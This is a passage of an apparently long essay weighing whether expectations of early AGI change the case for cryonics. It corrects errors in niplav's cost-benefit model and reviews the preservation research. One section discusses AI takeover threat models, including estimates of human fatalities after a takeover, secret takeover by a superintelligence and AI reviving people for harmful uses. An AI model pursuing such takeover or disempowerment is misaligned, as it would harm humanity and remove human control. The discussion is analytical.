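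How a member pays for preservation matters just as much. At the rate in *The cost of cryopreservation*, ten years of premiums on an $80,000 permanent policy come to $4,000, compared with about $1,600 for insurance whose premiums follow her risk of death. If the cures come and she cancels the permanent policy, she gets back only its cash value. Someone who prepays $80,000 and cannot get a refund does far worse, because with a 1.6% chance of needing preservation, she has paid about $49,000 for each percentage point of protection.

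The reasoning reverses for somebody who does not expect early cures. In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that whole life insurance costs about eight times as much as term insurance but gives about 256 times the benefit, because hardly anyone dies in a preservable way before middle age. The 256 is a guess, but a policy that lasts until death does have this advantage over one that expires at 50. The advantage disappears if ageing stops killing people before the term policy runs out. Expecting AGI soon therefore affects which policy to buy more clearly than whether to buy one.

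### Testing niplav's model

niplav's analysis is the most detailed published attempt to put a date for longevity escape velocity (LEV) into a calculation of whether to sign up. niplav wrote it as a short program in 2020. It considers a person of a given age and calculates the value of joining at each later age, using two formulas:

value = chance of still wanting to join × chance of living until then × (benefit − cost)

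benefit = 0.9 × 5% × quality × years gained × $50,000 × chance of dying before LEV

The 0.9 is the chance that a member who dies is preserved, and the 5% is the chance of revival after a good preservation. "Quality" lowers the 5% to account for the circumstances of death. niplav took the main causes of death at each age and guessed what condition each leaves the brain in, from 20% for Alzheimer's disease to 85% for heart disease, and the average came to about 65%. The $50,000 is the value of a year of life. niplav also multiplies the benefit by the chance of living to the age of joining, and reduces it for the risk that humanity dies out after the person's revival.

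niplav assumed that 5% of people who mean to join lose interest each year, so putting it off is costly. With LEV in 2080, joining at once was worth about $848,000 to a 20-year-old and $3 million to a 40-year-old. Without the loss of interest, a 20-year-old did best to wait until 52, though the gain from waiting was small.

In 2025, niplav ran the program again after Martin Randall asked about short AGI timelines. According to the replies in *Martin Randall's Shortform*, moving LEV to 2030 made the expected value "negative for people of any age". niplav also tried two later dates for a 30-year-old. With LEV in 2040, joining was worthwhile only between the ages of 41 and 45, and its value was less than $10,000. With LEV in 2050, joining immediately was worthwhile, but waiting 13 years gave the highest value, about $45,000. niplav kept the chance of revival at 5%, although an early AGI might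 raise it.

The published formulas reproduce the results for a 30-year-old. If LEV arrives in 2030, she has a 0.18% chance of dying first. The model values cover at about $3.2 million for someone certain to die before LEV, so it is worth about $6,000 to her. It costs about $95,000, a net loss of $89,000. With LEV in 2040, the formulas give the same window from 41 to 45, and with LEV in 2050 they give about $46,000 for joining at 43.

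But the formulas do not give a loss at every age. The chance of dying before 2030 rises steeply with age, and the benefit exceeds the cost from about age 56. A 70-year-old gains about $320,000. The most likely explanation is that niplav read the output too broadly. The program takes one person's current age and prints the value of joining at each later age, so a list of negative numbers for a young person means only that this person should never join.

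The loss at 30 also depends on a mistake. The program charges the full $90,000 price of preservation (which was Alcor's $80,000 for a head plus a $10,000 surcharge for members outside the United States and Canada) even if the person never dies. niplav wrote that insurers would price in the date of LEV accurately, in which case a person with a 0.18% chance of dying would pay about $160 for the insurance. The same mistake probably explains why niplav's separate simulation for a 20-year-old gave an average value of joining of $18 million but a median of about −$100,000. niplav attributed the median to runs in which LEV comes first, but in those runs the person would have paid some years of premiums and dues, and nobody would have paid for a preservation.

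A second mistake is that the program adds the chance of extinction to the chance of living to a given age, when extinction should reduce that chance. For a 30-year-old, it puts the chance of reaching 45 at about 102.5%. It also adds extinction to the chance of dying before LEV, so it treats the end of humanity as a death that leads to preservation and perhaps revival, which raises the value of cover when it should lower it. This error accounts for the whole gain with LEV in 2040. Someone who joins at 45 joins in 2040, when ageing has just stopped killing people and there is no time left for cover to be useful. The program still counts the 3.5% chance of extinction by then as a chance of needing preservation, and this is enough to make joining look worthwhile. The mistake makes no difference to someone who joins immediately, because the program starts counting extinction risk from the current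 year.

The program's death rates are also too low for the young. It uses a Gompertz curve, in which the risk of death grows exponentially with age. The curve fits the diseases of old age reasonably well but leaves out most accidents, suicides and homicides, which cause many of the deaths of people in their thirties. It puts a 30-year-old's chance of dying within five years at 0.18%, compared with 0.7% in the official table. For a 70-year-old its figure is too high, at 12.8% compared with 10.2%.

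The next table shows how the result for LEV in 2030 changes when the preservation price is charged only if the person dies, and then when official death rates replace the curve. Everyone in the table joins immediately, and niplav's other assumptions are unchanged, including about $4,700 in dues and fees.

| Age now | Formulas as published | Preservation paid for only on death | Official death rates as well | Break-even value of revival |
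|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −$89,000 | +$1,000 | +$18,000 | $26 million |
| 55 | −$8,000 | +$80,000 | +$100,000 | $8 million |
| 70 | +$320,000 | +$400,000 | +$320,000 | $4.7 million |

With the price corrected, the value is positive at all three ages, even with only five years of cover. The gain at 30 is small, and the estimate is a little too high because the 65% figure for preservation quality mostly reflects deaths in old age. With niplav's 55% figure for accidents, the gain falls from $18,000 to about $14,000.

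These gains depend on how much niplav thinks revival is worth. A revived life of 4,260 years at $50,000 a year, with about half taken off for the later risk of extinction, comes to roughly $110 million. Hanson's method puts revival at $5 million for a person who identifies fully with the copy. At that value, the 30-year-old loses about $4,300 over the five years, the 55-year-old loses $2,900 and the 70-year-old gains $1,000.

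## Does the risk of an AI catastrophe make it a worse bet?

Early cures would spare many people the need for cryopreservation, but only if AGI goes well. Many people who expect AGI soon also think it could kill everyone, which gives them a separate argument against signing up. An AI that wiped out humanity would also destroy the people in storage, so cryopreservation protects only against death from illness, ageing or accident. A 30% chance of extinction before anyone can revive the customer reduces the chance of revival to 70% of what it would otherwise be. Dues and premiums stay the same, so each dollar buys less protection.

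The claim about storage holds even if the catastrophe leaves the building standing. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* says a tank loses roughly 1% of its liquid nitrogen a day. With nobody to refill it, the tank would be empty within months.

### How much the risk takes away

The table applies the argument to the earlier examples of a year's cover at 30 and at 75, and to a person dying now who pays Alcor's $80,000 for head-only preservation. It assumes a 5% chance of revival if no catastrophe happens and, as before, that 60% of deaths lead to adequate preservation.

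| Chance of catastrophe | Chance of revival after adequate preservation | Break-even value at 30 | Break-even value at 75 | Break-even value for a person dying now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | $15 million | $3.8 million | $2.7 million |
| 5% | 4.75% | $15.8 million | $4.0 million | $2.8 million |
| 30% | 3.5% | $21.4 million | $5.5 million | $3.8 million |
| 90% | 0.5% | $150 million | $38 million | $27 million |

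A 5% risk of catastrophe hardly matters. A 30% risk raises the break-even value by 43%. That is small next to the thirtyfold spread in people's guesses about whether cryonics works, but it can change a close decision. For a 75-year-old who values revival at $5 million, a year's cover is worth buying if the risk is 5%, but not if it is 30%. For the person dying now, cryopreservation is still worth buying at 30%. At 90%, it isn't worth buying for either of them, and cover is no longer justified for the 30-year-old, even one who values revival at about $110 million, as niplav does.

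The exact risk estimate matters most to people who think the risk is high. Moving from a 30% risk to 35% raises the break-even value by about 8%, but moving from 90% to 95% doubles that value.

Many published estimates of the chance of revival already allow for the end of civilisation, and niplav's 5% comes from halving people's overall estimates. Multiplying an overall estimate by the chance of avoiding catastrophe therefore counts part of the risk twice. The table avoids this only because it defines the 5% as the chance of revival if there is no catastrophe.

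### Short timelines and high risk

People who expect AGI soon often also expect a high risk of catastrophe, since less time before AGI means less time to learn how to make it safe. But these are separate beliefs, and only the risk is a factor in the multiplication.

Suppose Anna expects AGI in 2030 and thinks it has a 5% chance of killing everyone, while Ben expects it in 2060 and puts the chance at 60%. If both die and are cryopreserved next year, Ben has to discount his chance of revival far more than Anna does, even though he expects AGI later, because his body would still be in storage in 2060 unless somebody had learned to revive him without AGI. Changing the date but not the risk would leave his discount the same.

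The date AGI arrives determines which years of cover should be discounted for the risk of catastrophe. Cover for a year before AGI needs the full discount, because anyone preserved that year still has to get through AGI's arrival. Cover for a year after AGI has gone well needs little or no discount. If a catastrophe kills a member who has not yet been preserved, she loses the dues she has paid but makes no further payments.

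*Cryonics Cost-Benefit Analysis* does not capture this. niplav takes the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about 16.5% for existential risk from all causes this century and spreads it evenly over the years, which puts only about 2.4% in the next ten years. Someone who expects AGI within the decade, and gives it a 30% chance of ending in extinction, would estimate more than ten times that risk for the same period. When Randall raised short timelines, niplav also tried a 40% risk before 2035, and joining was still not worth the cost. But the program handles extinction incorrectly, so this result can't be used to judge how much the risk reduces the value of joining.

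### An Alcor member's answer

In another LessWrong discussion, a user who put the chance of catastrophe at 90% asked how cryonics could still make sense. The user thought that most catastrophes would destroy the frozen people or the infrastructure that keeps them frozen, and that any revival would increasingly be carried out by a superintelligence with its own uses for humans, such as trade.

An Alcor member agreed "straightforwardly" that cryonics became a worse deal the more likely they were to die in a catastrophe. The member had signed up anyway, which is consistent, since a worse deal can still be worth its price. Another participant replied that people likewise keep planning for ordinary futures, whatever they think of the risk.

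Somebody else pointed out that a patient who is never revived loses only the hope of coming back. The user was not satisfied, because signing up takes effort and they considered the worst outcome on their list, revival by a hostile superintelligence, worse than staying dead.

One person who replied to Randall said they had not signed up because they expected a catastrophe and had a lot to work on. They did not think cryonics was a bad idea, but signing up had never seemed worth tens of hours. A high risk of catastrophe makes that time harder to justify.

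### Outcomes between extinction and success

Some AI catastrophes would take control from humans without killing everyone. If some stored people would be revived under AI rule, multiplying the chance of revival by one minus the probability of catastrophe reduces it too much.

Any estimate of how often an AI takeover would end in extinction is guesswork. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a set of rough estimates from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, puts the chance of literal extinction after a takeover at around 25%, and the expected share of living people who would die at around half. By its reasoning, the AIs' industrial growth would kill everyone as a side effect if the AIs had no reason to prevent it. But keeping humans physically alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach.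 Keeping people only as uploads (emulations) might take a trillionth. A very slight concern for humans could therefore be enough for the AIs to preserve them, and so could compensation from another civilisation that cared about humans.

A commenter on these notes gave at most a 10–15% chance that such an AI would care about people even a little, arguing that if developers had succeeded in making it care, it would probably not have taken over. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are more pessimistic. On the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they answer the question *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?* by calling extinction "overwhelmingly more likely". They compare the exceptions to drinking poison and surviving paralysed from the neck down.

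*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a milder future, in which AIs keep almost all the resources of the universe and humanity lives well on a tiny share. Farm animals suffer because people profit from the processes that harm them, but a technologically mature superintelligence would have no such use for humans and so no reason to mistreat them. The argument depends on the AI caring slightly about humanity, perhaps because developers trained it on human writing. One commenter thought this balance was fragile, because humanity would go extinct if the AI cared slightly less and would get a real share of power if it cared slightly more.

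For some people, most of the hope of revival comes from these futures. In a comment on *I will not sign up for cryonics*, one participant put the chance of avoiding extinction at 70% and the chance of a future mild enough to allow revival at 50%, a figure that already includes the risk of extinction. They also gave a 70% chance that preservation keeps enough of the mind and that storage lasts. Multiplying this by the 50% gives about 35%, more than ten times the 3% in the worked examples above. The participant called a future without disempowerment "a pipe dream currently", so nearly all of that 35% comes from worlds in which humans have lost control.

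Estimates of the risk AI poses to living people do not transfer directly to people in storage. An AI with a slight preference for keeping humans alive might not count legally dead bodies as humans. A takeover that killed half the population could also interrupt deliveries of liquid nitrogen. If the area around the facility were spared, though, the stored people might fare no worse than their neighbours. Nectome's chemically fixed clients would be less vulnerable to an interruption, since the company plans to keep them at −32°C and believes they would last more than a month at room temperature.

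An AI might also keep stored people for reasons other than kindness. It could want a record of life before AI, or expect to meet aliens who would pay for surviving humans. The commenter on Redwood Research's notes put the chance that trade with aliens, current or expected, would keep humans around at 5–10%. But an AI could keep people without reviving them. If it scanned a brain, stored the file as a historical document and never ran it, the person would be no better off than if they had been buried.

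Let p be the chance of an AI catastrophe, and let s be a stored person's chance of being revived into a life worth living after a catastrophe, as a fraction of their chance without one. The multiplier is then (1 − p) + p × s. If p is 5%, raising s from zero to 20% increases the multiplier from 0.95 to 0.96, which makes no practical difference. If p is 90%, the same change increases it from 0.10 to 0.28, and the break-even value for the 75-year-old falls from $38 million to about $14 million. The value of s therefore matters most to people who think a takeover is nearly certain. For those who agree with Yudkowsky and Soares, s is close to zero and the multiplier is about 1 − p.

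### Would a bad future revive anyone?

These sums rest on the assumption that a revived life would be worth living. niplav defends this by arguing that most bad futures contain no revival. Nuclear war, the collapse of civilisation and permanent totalitarian rule would stop people from developing the technology or leave them without the resources to use it. A malicious ruler would usually find it easier to create new people than to repair frozen ones. If niplav is right, being revived is evidence that the world has turned out fairly well.

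niplav allows three exceptions and considers all of them very unlikely. An algorithm that manages a trust fund might revive its customers to fulfil a contract, then keep them alive for centuries with nothing to do. A superintelligence might be cruel because of an error in its design or because a cruel person built it. Or beings indifferent to humans might revive someone to extract information about the past.

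The argument is convincing about nuclear war but much weaker about AI. niplav lists AI failure among the disasters that reduce human capabilities and so prevent revival. But a superintelligence that had taken control from humans would not be limited by their reduced capabilities. It might well be able to revive people, so revival would depend on whether it chose to. niplav also borrows two reasons for optimism from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, both of which assume that people are still in charge: people will bargain with each other to make a world that is good to live in, and some of them will be altruistic.

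niplav leaves out both futures in which a mildly benevolent AI revives people into good lives and futures in which an indifferent one revives them into bad lives. Without some estimate of how likely each is, we can't say whether including them would raise or lower the value of cover.

### The person who cannot refuse

Robert Ettinger, whose 1964 book *The Prospect of Immortality* launched the idea of cryonics, argued that being frozen was better than being buried because a customer had nothing to lose. If revival failed, they would stay dead, as they would have anyway. Philosophers call such a choice weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

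Daniel Story's *Cryonics: Traps and Transformations* (*Bioethics*, 2024) disputes this. Story defines a "Trap Situation" as one in which a person's life has permanently stopped being worth living and they cannot end it. Preserved people can't choose when they wake, who wakes them or what happens next. In one of Story's examples, a superintelligent AI revives someone for painful research. In another, a company keeps uploaded minds in a virtual world they can't leave and runs them at 10,000 times normal speed, so they experience 500,000 years of tedium in 50 years of ordinary time.

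Story does not estimate how likely this is. *Cryonics: The Trap Objection*, a shorter version from 2022, says only that the probability is above zero and hard to determine. A probability above zero is enough to refute the claim that a customer has nothing to lose, but it doesn't make cryonics a bad bet. Story accepts that cryonics might still be a good bet despite the risk, if somebody can show that traps are rare compared with good revivals.

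How rare bad revivals must be depends on how a person values a very long life. If a good revival brings niplav's 4,260 undiscounted years, and a year in Story's virtual world is as bad as an ordinary year is good, one revival into that world cancels about 117 good ones. On those assumptions, if the chance of a good revival is 5%, a 1 in 2,300 chance of the virtual world would make preservation worse than no preservation. Under Hanson's 2% discount, no life, good or bad, counts for more than about 50 years, so bad revivals would have to be about as common as good ones to cancel them.

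Cover at 30 is worthwhile mainly for people who count thousands of future years at full value, and those people must also take very long bad outcomes most seriously. niplav avoids part of this difficulty by leaving out extremely long and happy futures, so that tiny probabilities don't decide the result. Someone could leave out 500,000 years of misery for the same reason.

Story's second objection is that living in the distant future would probably change a person's goals and preferences so much that nobody can judge beforehand whether it would be good for them. This makes W, the worth of the revived life, more uncertain but not negative. The objection is also weaker if AGI comes early, because the world would have changed less by the time of revival.

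### Are living people any safer?

The Alcor member replied that anyone who lives through an AI takeover might also have an AI do unwanted things to their mind. This is true, but signing up still adds some danger for people who would otherwise have been dead by then.

Cryopreservation cover adds little to a young person's exposure to an AI catastrophe. If AGI arrives in ten years, a 30-year-old has about a 98% chance of being alive to face whatever it does. Cover adds to her exposure only if she dies first, which has a 1.6% chance. If 60% of such deaths lead to adequate preservation, the increase is about one percentage point. For a 75-year-old, who has a 37.5% chance of dying within ten years, it is over 22 points. The objection deserves more weight from older people, who otherwise have the best reasons to buy cover.

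The member also doubted that a hostile AI would prefer preserved people. Cryopreservation damages structure that the AI would have to reconstruct, and even if this were easy, scanning an intact brain would probably be easier. niplav makes a similar point about forced labour. If emulation were common, employers could copy the most capable living workers and would have little use for a few hundred damaged brains from storage. The one real danger niplav sees is that the law might protect living people from scanning but not preserved people.

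An early AGI also weakens Story's suggestion that researchers would value a revived person as a rare source on the past. That might be true in 2400, but in 2035 billions of people who remember the early twenty-first century would still be alive, unless the takeover had killed them.

The user who began the discussion thought one difference remained between living and preserved people. If an AI announced that it would upload everyone, living people might have time to decide whether to stay alive, but a preserved person would not. This advantage depends on a warning, and a sudden takeover might come without one.

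### Instructions to end storage

Customers can try to make some of these decisions in advance. Under a 2012 Alcor agreement that niplav quotes, Alcor would attempt revival only when it judged in good faith that this was in the member's best interests. Members could attach a written or recorded statement of their wishes, which would guide Alcor "where it is possible to do so". niplav suggests using the statement to refuse revival as an emulation or after a certain number of years, or to ask that storage end if an automated economy displaces humanity.

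Such requests don't automatically bind the provider. Alcor's *Cryopreservation Terms and Conditions* state that preserving a member does not mean Alcor has accepted the member's changes or requests, unless an authorised officer has done so in a signed document. A member who cares about an instruction to end storage therefore has reason to get that signature while alive.

Nectome goes further, according to a writer the company hired. Clients can set their own thresholds for the kinds of world events that would make continued storage too dangerous, and Nectome is prepared to cremate them if one occurs. The company has also said that if an upheaval destroyed both Nectome and its money, its last act would be to move clients who wanted preservation at all costs into permafrost and cremate the rest.

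These arrangements work only if the staff recognise the danger, agree that it meets the client's threshold and still control the building. They might have time to act during a slow loss of human control, but not if a superintelligence took over in secret. An instruction can also be too broad. One LessWrong participant estimates a 35% chance of revival, nearly all of it from scenarios in which AI only mildly disempowers humans. A client who asks for storage to end whenever AI takes control would rule out revival in those scenarios.

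## Would AGI make revival more likely, sooner or better?

The main argument that AGI soon makes cryopreservation a better bet is that it would leave less time for other things to go wrong while a person is in storage. Besides the risk of an AI catastrophe, the provider may go bankrupt, a war may cut off its supplies, or a new law may close it down.

### How long storage has to last

If storage has a 1% chance of failing for good each year, a person has a 78% chance (0.99^25) of still being preserved after 25 years and a 22% chance after 150 years. If an early AGI would allow revival after 25 years and a late one only after 150, the person is about 3.5 times as likely to last until revival if AGI comes early.

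An early AGI could therefore be very dangerous before this advantage disappeared. If the late AGI is perfectly safe and nothing else differs, the early one could carry up to about a 72% risk of catastrophe, because the remaining 28% of 78% is 22%. If the late AGI has a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the early one could have a 77% chance and be no worse.

The result depends heavily on the yearly risk:

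| Yearly chance that storage fails | Still preserved after 25 years | Still preserved after 150 years | Added catastrophe risk that cancels the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 86% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 88% | 47% | 47% |
| 1% | 78% | 22% | 72% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 92% |

Someone who trusts their provider to last has little to gain from a shorter wait, and even a modest risk of catastrophe outweighs that gain. The 72% also depends on the length of the wait, and falls to 53% if a late AGI would allow revival after 100 years instead of 150.

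In *Nectome*, an account of visiting the company of that name in 2026, the AI safety researcher Harms guesses that it has a 40% chance of falling apart over the next half-century if AI does not transform the world. That is about 1% a year. But a start-up is probably more fragile than Alcor, and people in storage can outlast their provider. When the storage company CryoSpan shut down in 2002, another cryonics organisation took over the care of its patients. Both points suggest that the rate for Alcor's members is below 1%, which would make the advantage from AGI soon smaller.

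AGI might also make each year of storage more dangerous. A participant in *Cryonics support is a cached thought?* objected that short timelines mean faster social change and so less stability. If AGI brings ten turbulent years, each with a 5% chance that storage fails, followed by 15 years at 1%, the chance of lasting 25 years is 51%, compared with 78% at a constant 1%. A 57% risk of catastrophe would then cancel the advantage of shorter storage, down from 72%. Without any catastrophe, the turmoil would have to raise the yearly storage risk to nearly 6% for all 25 years to cancel it.

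So AGI soon can still improve the odds of revival even if it brings a fair amount of upheaval, provided that storage is fairly risky to begin with and the alternative is a very long wait. Another participant thought cryonics was more likely to work if AI went well and less likely if it went badly, but less likely overall than it had seemed a few years earlier. These views are consistent for someone who puts a high probability on catastrophe.

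The wait for revival could also be long even if AGI seems close. Governments might agree to halt the development of more powerful AI, and a person cryopreserved the year before would then stay in storage for as long as the halt lasted.

### What a better AI could not repair

A shorter wait helps only if the preserved brain still contains the person. AGI could make it much more likely that somebody can read it, but it can't restore what was lost before storage began.

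Information about a brain is lost if different patterns of connections would have left the same damaged tissue, because even a perfect scan of that tissue cannot show which pattern the person had. An AI could narrow down the possibilities using its knowledge of other brains, the person's letters or relatives' memories. *Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI*, an essay by a writer whom Nectome hired, discusses reconstructing a person without their brain. The writer guesses that future technology might build a copy of a dead grandfather that his family could not tell from the real man, but that the copy would be shallow.

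Defenders of Alcor and Nectome disagree about how much an ordinary cryopreservation destroys. In a LessWrong discussion, one supporter of Alcor's method argued that information is extremely hard to erase, so the brain's connections could still be worked out despite the damage from ice crystals and shrinkage. A member of Nectome's staff accepted that, as a matter of physics, even cremation doesn't destroy information, but thought what mattered was how hard the information is to recover. In many conventional cases, the staff member said, this would be "incredibly difficult, even for superhuman AI".

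The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of damage. Conventional cryopreservation dehydrates the brain even when it goes well, because water leaves brain tissue faster than cryoprotectant enters it from the blood vessels. The brain shrinks, often to half its weight or less. The supporter of Alcor's method has a stronger case on this kind of damage, because shrinkage might compress the brain's structure without scrambling it.

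*Honey, I shrunk the brain* reviews a 2026 preprint in which Greg Fahy and colleagues tested this on rabbits. They treated the brains with M22, the cryoprotectant Alcor has used since 2005, then vitrified and rewarmed them. Under an electron microscope, the shrunken tissue had synapses (the junctions between brain cells) and apparently intact membranes, but it was too compressed to trace a single cell's fibres. Fahy's team also perfused rabbit brains with M22 and then partly diluted it, which made the cells look more normal. When they diluted it further, some cells burst. They report that they have solved this problem but have not yet published the data.

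The preprint also describes a brain donated by a 73-year-old man with terminal cancer. It was short of oxygen for two days before his legal death, and the cryoprotectant only started to flow three hours after he died. Small samples spent four years in liquid nitrogen. When the researchers partly rehydrated some of them, the cells regained their usual shapes under a light microscope. The researchers did not examine the rehydrated samples with an electron microscope, so it is unknown whether anyone could trace each synapse back to the cells it joins. The review's author, who favours chemical fixation, calls the work a clear step forward that leaves the main uncertainties open.

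Nectome has a stronger case about delay after death, which does a different kind of damage. Within minutes of the heart stopping, the cells lining the brain's small blood vessels swell and clots form, so preservative cannot reach the tissue those vessels supply. Harms believes that most cryonics clients are cryopreserved more than a day after legal death, and gives only a 15% chance that a typical client's brain is adequately perfused in the regions that matter most. Ice then damages any tissue the cryoprotectant hasn't reached.

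Nectome's experiments show how soon after death preservation must begin. *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, a post by the company's founder, Aurelia Song, describes the brain of a 46-year-old man whose body she began to perfuse about 90 minutes after his death. She calls it the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen. But the foundation's Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist, reviewed the images and did not think the brain's connections were traceable. Experiments on rats then led the company to set a limit of twelve minutes. In tests on pigs, according to Hoodline's *Portland Brain Freezing Startup Plots Leap From Pig to People* (2026), brains were well preserved if the procedure began within about 14 minutes of cardiac arrest, but cells had clearly broken down if it began after about 18.

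Within that limit, the results are much better. In one demonstration, Song waited five minutes after a rat's heart had stopped before preserving its brain, to simulate the time surgery would take on a person. Andrew Critch, whose fund was considering supporting Nectome, watched. Song kept half of the brain at −32°C overnight and the other half in an oven at 60°C, which she considers equivalent to at least a week at room temperature. Critch chose eight slices at random, had a laboratory in Berkeley image them and consulted several neuroscientists. He concluded that the connections were traceable and the two halves almost equally well preserved, and he recommended a $550,000 investment.

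Eight slices from one rat are a small sample, and Nectome had not yet preserved a paying human client when Harms visited. Its pigs were young and healthy, but its clients will be dying and often old, and may take almost an hour to die after drinking the prescribed drugs. Harms gives a 45% chance that full perfusion will be impossible in at least a quarter of cases.

An AGI could therefore help many people whose brains only shrank, but it would help far fewer of those who lay in a mortuary for a day. When healthy 30-year-olds die, they are more likely than most people to die suddenly, and so to be in the second group.

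### Is structure enough?

Even a perfectly preserved brain is useful only if its structure contains the person's memories and personality. If memories depend on activity that stops at death, no later technology can read them from the tissue.

Some evidence comes from brain tissue that works again after storage. In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) took thin slices from the brains of adult mice, including the hippocampus, which is important for memory. They vitrified the slices, stored them for up to seven days and rewarmed them. The slices then used oxygen at about three-quarters of the normal rate and passed signals between cells. Rapid stimulation also strengthened their synapses for at least an hour, an effect called long-term potentiation that many neuroscientists think underlies learning.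 The synapses grew 38% stronger, compared with 58% in fresh slices, but the difference could be due to chance.

The team also vitrified whole mouse brains inside the skull. Only one in three attempts with their final method produced usable tissue, and the brains lost about 30% of their mass on average. Slices from the successful attempts still showed long-term potentiation. The researchers could not test whether this recovery lasted, because brain slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours. The brains also had not gone through a slow death or a delay before preservation. The researchers warn that their methods do not transfer directly to large organs.

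The experiment shows that brain tissue can restart after all molecular movement has stopped, which is encouraging for biological revival. It could not show whether a particular memory had survived, because recall can't be tested in a slice of brain. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* describes an experiment that did test memory, in which the tiny worm *C. elegans* kept behaviour it had learned before cryopreservation. But one of the article's authors ran that study, nobody has independently repeated it, and the worm has about 300 neurons, while a human has roughly 86 billion.

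Because there is so little direct evidence, researchers have turned to expert opinion. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists conducted between August and October 2024. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that a brain successfully preserved with aldehydes would keep enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. They gave a median 40% chance that someone could in theory use such a brain to create an emulation with the original's long-term memories, rising to 62% if researchers had also recorded the activity of that brain's cells during life.

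Respondents disagreed sharply on the first question, with answers clustered around 10% and 75% and relatively few near the median. The 33 specialists in the physical basis of memory gave a median of 30%, compared with 50% for the others, though this difference could be due to chance. Only 12% of the invited specialists and 7% of the other invitees replied. Kendziorra belongs to the European Biostasis Foundation, which has an interest in the subject, but invitees were told only that the survey was about the neuroscience of memory.

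Doctors were more sceptical. *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 334 American physicians. The survey described an elderly patient preserved within minutes of a cardiac arrest, with scans and biopsies showing the brain intact down to its synapses. The physicians' median estimate was a 25.5% chance that enough of the patient's memory and personality remained for revival to be possible, even in the distant future. When asked more generally whether preservation might allow revival, 28% found the idea plausible and 47% implausible. Physicians who knew more about preservation gave higher estimates, either because the evidence persuaded them or because people who already like the idea are more likely to read about it.

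Most physicians are not experts on memory. Both groups were judging a hypothetical case with excellent preservation, not a real customer's brain, so their answers are better read as upper limits.

They also limit what AGI can do. In the earlier worked example, 60% of deaths led to adequate preservation, and revival then had a 5% chance, for a total of 3%. Suppose instead that 60% is only the chance that the procedure goes well, and that the physicians are right that a well-preserved brain has a 25.5% chance of retaining the person's information. Even if a friendly superintelligence were certain to revive everyone whose information survived, the total would be about 15%. The break-even value for the 30-year-old would fall from $15 million to $2.9 million, or to $1.9 million with the neuroscientists' 40%. That is a great improvement, but AGI could not raise the odds further without better preservation.

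### From a preserved brain to a running one

How soon revival could follow AGI depends on how much work remains, and emulation still needs a great deal. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A computer model based on such a map partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour, but feeding is an instinct, and the model did not recover anything an individual fly had learned. In 2025 another group published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, roughly a five-hundredth of a mouse's brain.

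Nobody can yet image the whole brain of a large mammal in this detail. Hayworth judged Song's preserved pig brain for his own foundation's prize by examining samples from randomly chosen regions, at resolutions as fine as 8 nanometres. Scanning an entire human brain at that resolution would produce about 2.3 sextillion points. At one byte each, the raw scan alone would take up more than two billion terabytes, without any of the connections traced.

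The neuroscientists in the 2024 survey gave median estimates for the first emulation of around 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of a human emulation by about 2075 and a 90% chance by 2200. Only about one in ten thought the chance of ever achieving a human emulation was below 10%.

These dates probably overstate the wait for someone who expects AGI soon. Respondents were not asked to assume AGI, and an AI that could do a neuroscientist's work might speed up everything that depends on thinking, such as tracing fibres in images and modelling how cells behave. It would still take time to build and run the scanners and to test the method on animals whose memories researchers can check. The first real test may come before then, as researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved brain reportedly expect to succeed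 within about five years.

*Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* suggests that cryopreserved people should perhaps expect revival "closer to 2050 than 2350". If AGI arrives in 2030, that allows about twenty years to develop the technology. If AGI instead needed fifty years, because so much of the work is physical, revival would come around 2080. At a 1% yearly risk of being lost from storage, a person who dies in 2027 would have a 59% chance of remaining in storage until then, compared with 37% if revival came in 2125.

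Someone who would accept only biological revival gains less from progress in scanning and would need conventional cryopreservation. The mouse experiments are more encouraging for biological revival than for emulation.

### Who would pay?

Hanson's list of conditions for cryonics to work included someone willing to pay for revival. An early AGI affects who that might be.

Clients may already have paid for their revival. Harms estimates that Nectome will put about $30,000 into an endowment for each client, or roughly 100 times the yearly cost of storage. The supporter of Alcor's method thought this meant that Nectome was planning for only a hundred years, after which it would have to abandon its clients. Nectome replied that the endowment is meant to last indefinitely, since a return of only 1% above inflation would cover storage. It also said that its price includes a budget for revival.

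A long wait would let such a fund grow. If it earned 3% a year above inflation and storage cost $300 a year, $30,000 would become about $52,000 after 25 years and $1.7 million after 150. There would therefore be much less money to pay for an early revival, when the technology would be new and probably expensive. This matters a great deal if the first revivals are as expensive as today's most complicated surgery, but less if AGI makes skilled work so cheap that revival costs little, or makes investments far more valuable.

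Relatives are the other obvious source of money, and they are more likely to be alive if revival comes early. At the death rates used earlier, a 55-year-old widow would probably be alive after 15 years but almost certainly not after 50. A 30-year-old daughter would have a 60% chance of being alive after 50 years. After 150 years, the person in storage would have to rely on the provider, distant descendants or strangers.

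*Planning for Preservation in the Age of AI* suggests that strangers might help revive people for their memories of things that no book can fully record, such as growing up without electricity or losing a brother in the Second World War. Like the historical interest that Story describes, this motive is weaker if AGI makes revival possible soon.

If AGI ends ageing, providers may also lose the customers they depend on. Few healthy people would join, and existing members would have less reason to pay dues. Alcor's trusts might still protect the people already in its tanks, but an organisation with hardly any members has fewer people who want revival to succeed.

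### Waking after twenty years or two hundred

An early revival might also be worth more to the person who wakes up. How much more depends on why they prefer it.

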